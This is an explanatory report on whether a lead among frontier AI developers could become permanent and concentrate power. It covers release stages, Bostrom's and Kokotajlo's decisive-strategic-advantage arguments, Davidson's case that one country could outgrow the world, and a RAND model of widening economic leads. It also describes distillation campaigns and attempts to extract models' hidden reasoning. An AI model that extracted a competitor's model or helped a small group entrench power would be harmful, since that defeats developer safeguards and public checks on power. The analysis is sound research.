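# First-mover advantage and competition in frontier AI: how a race between developers may concentrate power

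## What it means to be first in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence built so far. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. A model is the trained program, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that computers adjust during training until the outputs are useful. Training a frontier model takes so much compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that only a few companies can pay for it. Those companies compete closely. Each can use its new systems before its customers and rivals can, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

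First-mover advantage is the usual term for any benefit the leader might gain by arriving first, whether or not it lasts. It could come from a week at the top of a ranking or from a monopoly that is never broken.

### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Three American companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lead the field. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all three released new flagship models within nine days in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available the next day, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th.

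Which developer is first depends on when and how you measure. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went on sale, it led a composite index of AI benchmarks with 59 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Those scores did not cover Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released the day before, or GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had yet to release. Anthropic claims its new models lead on most benchmarks, but its own comparison shows Fable 5.2 behind Carbon on at least one, AutomationBench, by 51.4% to 53.9%. People also don't always prefer the newest model. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, found it intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and kept working mostly with Opus 5.5.

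The same index showed a gap behind the leaders. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 50, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 46, and Elon Musk's Grok 4.7 scored 34. China's other prominent developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and StepFun. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and Chinaz's *AI日报* included StepFun's Step 5 among the new releases in early December. Meta and Moonshot are arguably near enough to the top to count as frontier developers, but whether the others do depends on how broadly one defines "near".

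New models arrive so quickly that any list like this is out of date within weeks. According to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched twelve major proprietary models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that point.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world bipolar, dominated by the United States and China. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of the computing power in large groups of AI chips) and China had 15%. These figures are a year and a half old, so they are only a rough guide to relative size. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to lead in some part of the supply chain instead.

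### One model from training to release

Being first to build a model is different from being first to use it, and how developers release a model to the public shows the difference. Anthropic's 5.2 model is a useful example because the company sells it in two versions.

During training, only the developer has the model. Its staff can test partly trained versions, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

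Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before, or without, releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's engineers used the model before release to complete software migrations that Anthropic claims would otherwise have been infeasible. Its scientists had used a version of the earlier Mythos 5 without the public safeguards to speed up protein design roughly tenfold, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

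A restricted release gives a model, or its strongest features, only to chosen users. According to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, selected partners had preview access to Fable 5.2 for some time before its launch. On launch day, the start-up Physical Superintelligence published a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the limits of quantum computing, and credited an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic would not confirm or deny that the model was Fable 5.2, but in either case the start-up had used a model that its competitors could not buy.

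Mythos 5.2 remains at this restricted stage. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but without Fable's strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for access, and Anthropic verifies them before granting it.

A model on general sale is available to anyone who pays. Fable 5.2 went on general sale on 9 November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Customers buy the model's answers, but its weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so Anthropic can change the price, refuse a request or withdraw the product. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, Anthropic withdrew earlier Fable and Mythos models because of US government directives.

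The last stage is open weights, where a developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the model. Once published, the weights cannot be taken back. Fable 5.2 has not reached this stage and may never do so. TecAdmin lists all the main November releases as closed, including Alibaba's. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is an open model. More than 40 providers sell access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* gives competition among them as one reason for its low price. The American company Cognition trained its SWE-2.1 coding model on top of an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*.

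Companies differ in how they move through the stages. Google gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders nearly two weeks before general sale. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, notes that a version with fewer guardrails is still available only to that group. Anthropic launched its restricted and general versions on the same day.

### A lead in months and a lead in capability

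"Lead" can mean how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, or how much better the leader's system is today. The rate of progress connects the two. If a follower is *m* months behind and the leader improves by *r* points a month on some test, the gap in capability is roughly *r* × *m*. For a follower six months behind, the gap is about six points when the leader improves by one point a month. If progress speeds up to two points a month and the follower stays six months behind, the gap grows to about twelve. A claim that the lead is unchanged and a claim that it has doubled can therefore both be right, because one measures time and the other measures capability.

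Lags in months are also hard to observe. The catch-up lag is the time a follower needs to match a capability the leader has shown, and outsiders usually measure it between public releases. If a leader uses a model in-house for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases an equal model eight months after that release, having had it in-house for one month, the public lag is eight months, but the follower was ten months behind in actual use.

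The size of a capability gap depends on the test. According to scores in the Hindustan Times report, Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra by less than three points on one cybersecurity benchmark, SEC-bench Pro (88.2% to 85.4%), and by more than twelve on another, ExploitGym (54.8% to 42.4%). Neither figure shows how much more a user could do with the better model. A small gap might separate a system that can break into a well-defended network from one that can't, while a large gap might make no difference to anyone's work.

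### What going first has meant in other industries

Business researchers debated first-mover advantage long before language models were sold. In *First‐mover advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) surveyed the theory and evidence on why pioneering firms gain or lose, and traced the gains to technological leadership, early capture of scarce assets and customers' switching costs.

Technological leadership is knowing how to do something before others do, through experience or research. The obvious example in AI is AI research automation, in which a developer's models speed up its work on the next ones. Denar reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's AI progress, though this estimate is very uncertain.

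Compute is the scarce asset. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute capacity. Of these, only Google is also one of the three leading developers. The companies that lead in models are therefore only partly the same as those that control compute. Under the 1988 account, we would not expect this split if the first mover had captured both.

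Switching costs are the money and effort a customer must spend to change supplier. Companies write software around how a particular model behaves. TecAdmin notes that even moving from an older Claude model to Fable 5.2 can break code, because Fable 5.2 returns an error when a program forces it to use a particular tool. Such errors are a nuisance but probably not much of a barrier to switching. International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* reported that subscribers to GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, could select Carbon on the day it went on sale.

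Going first also has disadvantages, which Lieberman and Montgomery described as advantages for late entrants. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's investments. In AI, they can do this through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic has tightened its safeguards against distillation in the 5.2 models, so the company evidently takes the threat seriously.

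Late entrants also avoid uncertainty that the pioneer faced. Chinaz reported that OpenAI shut down Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling AI agents, 14 months after launching the product family it belonged to. A competitor still deciding whether to build such a tool could learn from that outcome without building one.

Shifts in technology can let new competitors into a market. Demand is growing for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, and Google and Microsoft have both designed chips for it (Shivam, 2026, *AI in 2026*). Nvidia entered the AI chip market early and now competes with some of its largest customers. According to Stead and Hobbs, however, it still held 83% of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026.

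The remaining disadvantage is inertia, the difficulty an established firm has in changing course. Apple had a voice assistant, Siri, more than a decade before the current models existed. In January 2026, after delays to a more personal version of Siri, Apple agreed to base its future models on Google's Gemini. Inertia is one possible explanation for the delays.

Lieberman himself is cautious about first-mover advantage, and UCLA Anderson Review calls him arguably the field's loudest sceptic. He and Montgomery found that samples of "pioneering" companies included many followers that had entered after the real pioneer failed. Leaving out the failures makes going first look safer than it was. Judging first-mover advantage by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 2026 risks the same mistake, since all three are survivors.

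### Three levels of power concentration

A developer can have a commercial advantage without having power over other people. Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Power concentration is a large shift of economic, political or military control to a few people, companies or states, with weaker checks on them. It can happen at three levels.

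Power inside a company depends on who directs the AI systems and who could stop that person. Stead and Hobbs point out that company leaders have always needed a coalition of board members and senior executives. Leaders with AI systems loyal to them might need that coalition less.

The division of capability, customers and compute matters both among companies and among countries. Among countries, the division of chip factories matters too, so a country can be important without a leading model of its own. Taiwan, for example, has the chipmaker TSMC, which manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

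A single change can spread power at one level and concentrate it at another. If three developers stayed level with each other while each replaced most of its researchers with AI, the balance between the companies would not change. Within each company, though, control would move from hundreds of employees, who could object or leave, to the few people who instruct the systems. Open weights can have both effects. When Moonshot publishes a model, companies like Cognition can build products without training their own base model, which spreads capability among companies. But if most of them came to build on Chinese models, they would depend on one country's developers for the next version, even though nobody could take the current one away.

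A company's relationship with its own government affects all of this, because each can control something the other needs. Segal describes how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Stead and Hobbs set a somewhat lower bar for "extreme" concentration of power. Under their definition, a small group must use AI to gain power, use that power to severely disempower most people, and entrench the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

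### The main views and what divides them

Some writers think an early lead can become permanent, perhaps through what the research organisation RAND calls a decisive economic advantage. This is a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Others expect rivals to catch up because they can copy much of what a leader has shown to be possible. Others think the order of the developers matters less than who owns the capital and the compute. Some worry that competition forces every developer into racing (developing as fast as possible) when it would prefer pacing (deliberately going slower so that safety work can keep up). Some argue that a careful developer should stay in front because a less careful one would otherwise take its place.

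Much of the disagreement is about whether automating AI research is speeding up the work enough to widen a lead, given that followers can automate too. People also disagree about whether keeping a model private or releasing it changes who gains from it, and whether a company or country can turn a technical lead into power over others, who have their own laws, money and armies. Finally, they disagree about whether one project, many rivals or a shared pace of development would concentrate power least.

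## The view that an early lead can become permanent

The idea that one AI project could gain a permanent lead comes largely from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considered how long AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition researchers call the takeoff. The policy researcher Miles Brundage explains in his *superintelligence review* that Bostrom allowed for a slow takeoff but thought people should take a fast or moderate one seriously. In a fast or moderate takeoff, a single project might gain a decisive strategic advantage over all the others.

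A fast takeoff turns a lead of months into an enormous lead in capability. If the takeoff lasts three weeks and the second-placed project is six months behind, the leader will finish more than five months before its rival starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the same rival will go through nearly all of it alongside the leader.

### If progress is gradual

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) estimated a chance of at least 30% that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to, even without a sudden jump. Many people found such a jump unrealistic and expected continuous growth across many projects, with trade and theft spreading new technology and coalitions forming against any frontrunner. Kokotajlo accepted most of this picture and assumed, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano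 had forecast, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. Kokotajlo, who admits he is not a historian, thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough.

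He used a simple model to show how a project might get such a lead. In the model, each project discovers innovations and either publishes them for everyone to use or hoards them for itself. The project with the largest hoard therefore has more innovations to use than any rival, even if the rest of the world combined is discovering more.

Hoarding fails if secrets leak or if the project has to sell its technology to survive. Kokotajlo expected neither problem to grow as fast as the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. AI companies can go for years without a profit if investors are willing to fund them. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought secrets leaked much more easily from a whole economy than from one company. He also doubted that the followers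 could easily form a coalition to share their research, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained a mistake he had later found in this argument. He had confused a lead in capability, which he counted in ideas, with a lead in time. If a leader has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover ten a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 100 ideas a year and the leader's hoard stays at 30, the lead shrinks to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hoard 300 ideas.

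Whether an early lead can become permanent depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that rely entirely on their own ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, so the distance grows slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

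He concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible. He guessed that it would probably be enough for one company to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but he gives no calculation for that number. If he is right about the mechanism, automating AI research could add to a developer's advantage in two ways, by speeding up its work and by moving more of that work inside the company.

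### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson describes how a country could become dominant without conquest. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he asks whether the leading country's economy could eventually produce more than 99% of global output.

Under exponential growth, a country can't increase its relative lead over a rival growing at the same rate. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will stay eight times the size. Davidson thinks a lead could widen because growth may become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, once AI and robots can do all cognitive and physical work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can, would let a country use its extra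 output to make more workers, which it can't do now. Those workers would produce still more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

His illustration uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so bigger economies grow faster. If k is 0.01, two countries with outputs of 3 and 2 start out growing at 3% and 2% a year. After 20 years their outputs are 7.5 and 3.3. After 30 years they are 30 and 5, and after 33 years, 300 and about 6. Soon after that the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit.

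Trade makes it harder for a leader to make its lead permanent. Countries that trade freely grow as one unit, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, would fall behind a bloc of all other countries. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

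However, no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce advanced chips alone. Davidson thinks a leader might accept such a delay, because losing a few weeks or months of growth would matter little if the economy were soon doubling every year. The leader could also decouple from other economies gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms of trade.

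The objection Davidson finds most convincing in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is that followers can copy. A leader has to discover each technology, while its rivals can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page thinks stopping the spread would be easier than Davidson suggests, because once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human employee will know the secrets, and it should be simpler to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. This argument assumes the developer can control its systems and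 keep hackers out.

Technology presumably has limits, and when the leader reaches them, others can catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could still make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, which far exceed those on Earth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output for a while could claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after losing its technical lead.

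Davidson also considers whether one company could do the same, and thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would have to build more physical capital than everyone else owns before the monopoly ended. The world has around $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI has already improved itself well beyond AGI. The company would also need its government not to intervene.

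### RAND's model of a widening lead

Whether copying beats compounding depends on how strong each is. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND to find out where the balance tips. It has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- The technology gap, Δx, is how much more productive the leader's AI and other methods are.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more labour the leader gets per person by putting AI to work across its economy.
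- The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Three equations give the speed at which the gaps change:

- Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)
- Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)
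- Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade, after which the outcome depends on the other terms.

Each λ (lambda) measures a gap's effect on itself. A negative λ means the gap closes when nothing else is acting on it, because followers imitate and invest. If λx is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means the technology gap widens on its own, because better AI helps the leader make still better AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence-explosion dynamic.

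The other terms connect the gaps. β is learning by doing, where running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it. Only AI that is running counts, so the technology equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. ρ is the extra deployment that better technology makes possible. τ slows deployment when the leader tries to deploy more than its hardware allows, and μ is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware.

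The income gap, Δy, depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

Δy = 0.3·Δκ + 0.7·(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in capital. Suppose the leader has technology twice as good and twice as much effective labour per person. With equal capital, its income is about 2.6 times the follower's. But higher productivity attracts investment, and once capital has fully adjusted, the leader's income is four times the follower's. Sytsma runs the model with both fast and slow capital adjustment. Slow adjustment delays the income gap but can't stop a technology gap that is already self-reinforcing.

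### How a lead can grow without self-improving AI

Sytsma's most interesting result concerns what happens when λx and λz are both negative, so that each gap would close if left alone. The lead can still grow. If the head start has ended and hardware is plentiful, it grows whenever

β × ρ > λx × λz

A deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|, because at that point learning adds as much to the gap as imitation removes. That technology gap then supports a new deployment gap. If the new deployment gap is larger than 1, the leader gains more in each cycle than it loses to imitation. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

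He gives several archetypes, or sets of illustrative values. In the flywheel archetype, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both decay rates are −0.2. The left side of the condition is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. In the scaling wall archetype, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both decay rates are −0.25. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the blocs return to parity.

The values of β and ρ in the flywheel archetype are close to the top of the 0-to-1 range Sytsma allows, and he says neither has an empirical precedent. The archetype therefore shows that runaway growth without self-improving AI is possible in the model, but not whether any real economy is near the threshold.

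Hardware changes the condition. When the leader runs short of it, deployment can grow only as fast as hardware does, and the loop runs through income instead. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more again. With fast capital adjustment, this loop widens the lead when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The flywheel archetype also passes this test, by 0.09 to 0.02, but the lead grows much more slowly. Under the same equations, the logarithm of the gap would eventually double about once a year with plentiful hardware and about once every four and a half years with scarce hardware.

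In another archetype, the "stable gap", the shortage of hardware decides the outcome. Its β of 0.2 and ρ of 0.4 would be enough for runaway growth if hardware were plentiful (0.08 against a threshold of 0.0225), but they fall short under the hardware condition (0.01 against 0.015). The lead therefore shrinks, but it takes about 30 years to halve on the logarithmic scale, so it appears to last over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates.

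### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing them at random from wide ranges. He counted how many runs converge, meaning the lead eventually disappears, and how many reach a 100-fold income gap by year 20. To reach that gap starting from parity, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

| Head start | Capital adjustment | Runs that converge | Runs with a 100-fold income gap by year 20 |
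|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether a lead closes, but it makes an extreme gap more likely within 20 years. The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the row, are unstable but had not reached the 100-fold mark. In these runs, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's by year 20, so "diverging" can describe a fairly modest lead.

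Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λx. Another 80 runs reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

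He then tested whether a follower could respond. In each run that had ended in a 100-fold gap, he waited until the leader's income was five times the follower's and then applied one of two policies for the rest of the period. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through procurement rules and technical standards.

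Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases, medium denial in 68% and weak denial in 30%. With self-reinforcing technology, even strong denial prevented the gap in only about 12% of cases, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Containment did much worse. Its strong version prevented the gap in 19% of cases without self-reinforcing technology and 1% with it.

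Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this better when technology is self-reinforcing, where strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower started early. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points, and the strength of the policy made a large difference. These success rates rest on only about 80 runs.

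### How much the result depends on its inputs

These figures depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they aren't the odds of one bloc dominating the world economy. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made five-eighths of the draws positive. In his equations a positive λx always makes the lead unstable, whatever the other values are, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were bound to diverge.

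About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx. The overall figure of roughly half is mostly due to the proportion of runs in each group. Giving self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance, with the rest of the model unchanged, would lower the overall figure to about 13%.

The top of the range is also debatable. Sytsma got 0.50 by starting from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. He took a middle value of four and assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. He also assumed that only the leader has automated its research. If the follower does too, much of the difference disappears.

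Sytsma's use of the result has a further problem. If a leader improves faster than its rival by a constant margin, the logarithmic gap between them grows by the same amount each year. Sytsma entered the margin as λx, which multiplies the gap, so the gap grows faster as it gets larger. At λ = 0.50, it doubles about every 17 months. Such feedback may exist, but a constant difference in speed isn't evidence for it.

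Denial does poorly partly because of the same choice. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which will usually leave it positive when the starting value can be as high as 0.50. A policy that stopped the leader's AI from improving itself would do better in the model, but he didn't test one.

The model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a bloc can keep adding AI workers without being held back by a shortage of people. Sytsma shows that relaxing this assumption needn't prevent a decisive economic advantage. However, relaxing it does weaken any feedback that runs through deployment while people remain important to production. His results therefore describe a world that already has AGI, and we can't infer from them whether a lead held in December 2026 will last.

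The gap in the model also need not keep widening forever. Sytsma holds the rate of copying constant however far behind the follower falls. He notes that if followers copied faster when they had more to copy, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size. He also leaves out alliances and loss of control over the AI systems, and he does not claim that a richer bloc could force others to obey it.

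The model's most important limitation for competition between developers may be that it compares economies. In the model, a bloc that falls behind in income stays behind because it has less to spend on hardware. A company that falls behind, however, can raise money from investors or draw on another business. Google, for example, could pay for data centres out of its advertising revenue even in a year when its models trailed everyone else's.

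## The view that rivals catch up

A company that falls behind can also copy the leader, which Davidson thought was the most convincing objection to his own argument. People who expect leads to fade think copying is too fast for any developer to stay ahead for long, and recent history partly supports them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held first place for about a year on a broad index of capability compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

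### How followers catch up

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Ho asks whether each way of catching up helps followers more than leaders, since one that helps both equally would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

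Anyone can use published research. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper, and every major developer now builds on it. Followers sometimes need much less information than that. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made few details public. But leaders can use their followers' research too. When DeepSeek describes a more efficient training method, OpenAI can apply it with far more compute.

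Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of what didn't work. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a smaller French company. Others move to the leading companies, which pay better. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

Just knowing that a result is possible can help rivals achieve it. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon matched Roger Bannister once he had broken that barrier. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Followers can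 learn from a leader's success which approach to try, but they still have to work out the details. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach any given capability. A follower with a fixed budget will therefore eventually reach the leader's current level. But it won't necessarily get closer to the leader, who can use the same algorithms and may benefit more from them. The Transformer, for example, saves more compute in larger training runs. Ho also doubts that followers will discover algorithms faster than leaders, because testing new ones takes a lot of compute.

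Ho thinks distillation helps followers most. When DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's open models on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1% on a set of difficult science questions, against 71.5% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8%. His rough guess is that distillation lets a follower reach a given capability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Followers probably also need their own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

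Ho concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though he says his evidence is limited. His conclusion is compatible with followers staying only a few months behind.

### The dispute over distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

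In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese developers and described distillation as the core of their AI strategy. If that is right, Chinese companies are keeping up largely because American ones sell access to their models.

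Public evidence doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens of data from Claude, according to Ho, and a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens. The alleged campaigns were therefore large enough to matter, but their size doesn't show that distillation contributed more than the companies' own research.

The latest allegation is that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. It comes from anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no one has independently published logs or training data to confirm it. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. The American companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Brookings' *Why Washington fears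 China's open-source AI* (2026) says that they want the US government to regulate Chinese distillation and that the Chinese models are cheaper than theirs.

Better evidence may come soon, because the leaders are making distillation harder. Anthropic claims that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded about half the time against GPT-6 Astra and almost never against GPT-6.2 Astra. If Chinese developers depend mainly on distillation, they should fall further behind over the next year.

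However, the sources for the GPT-6 Astra allegation said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI. If so, one leading developer can't stop distillation alone while a competitor sells a similar model with weaker defences.

### How long it takes

Most estimates of the catch-up lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

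The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the ranges. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

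AISI also puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind overall, which seems generous. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. But on the cyber range for which AISI published detailed results, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

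The lag looks longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, set a series of score thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The team suspects that open developers train towards the public tests. Part of the difference might also come from outside companies running the open models badly, since testers often use such companies to keep their questions private.

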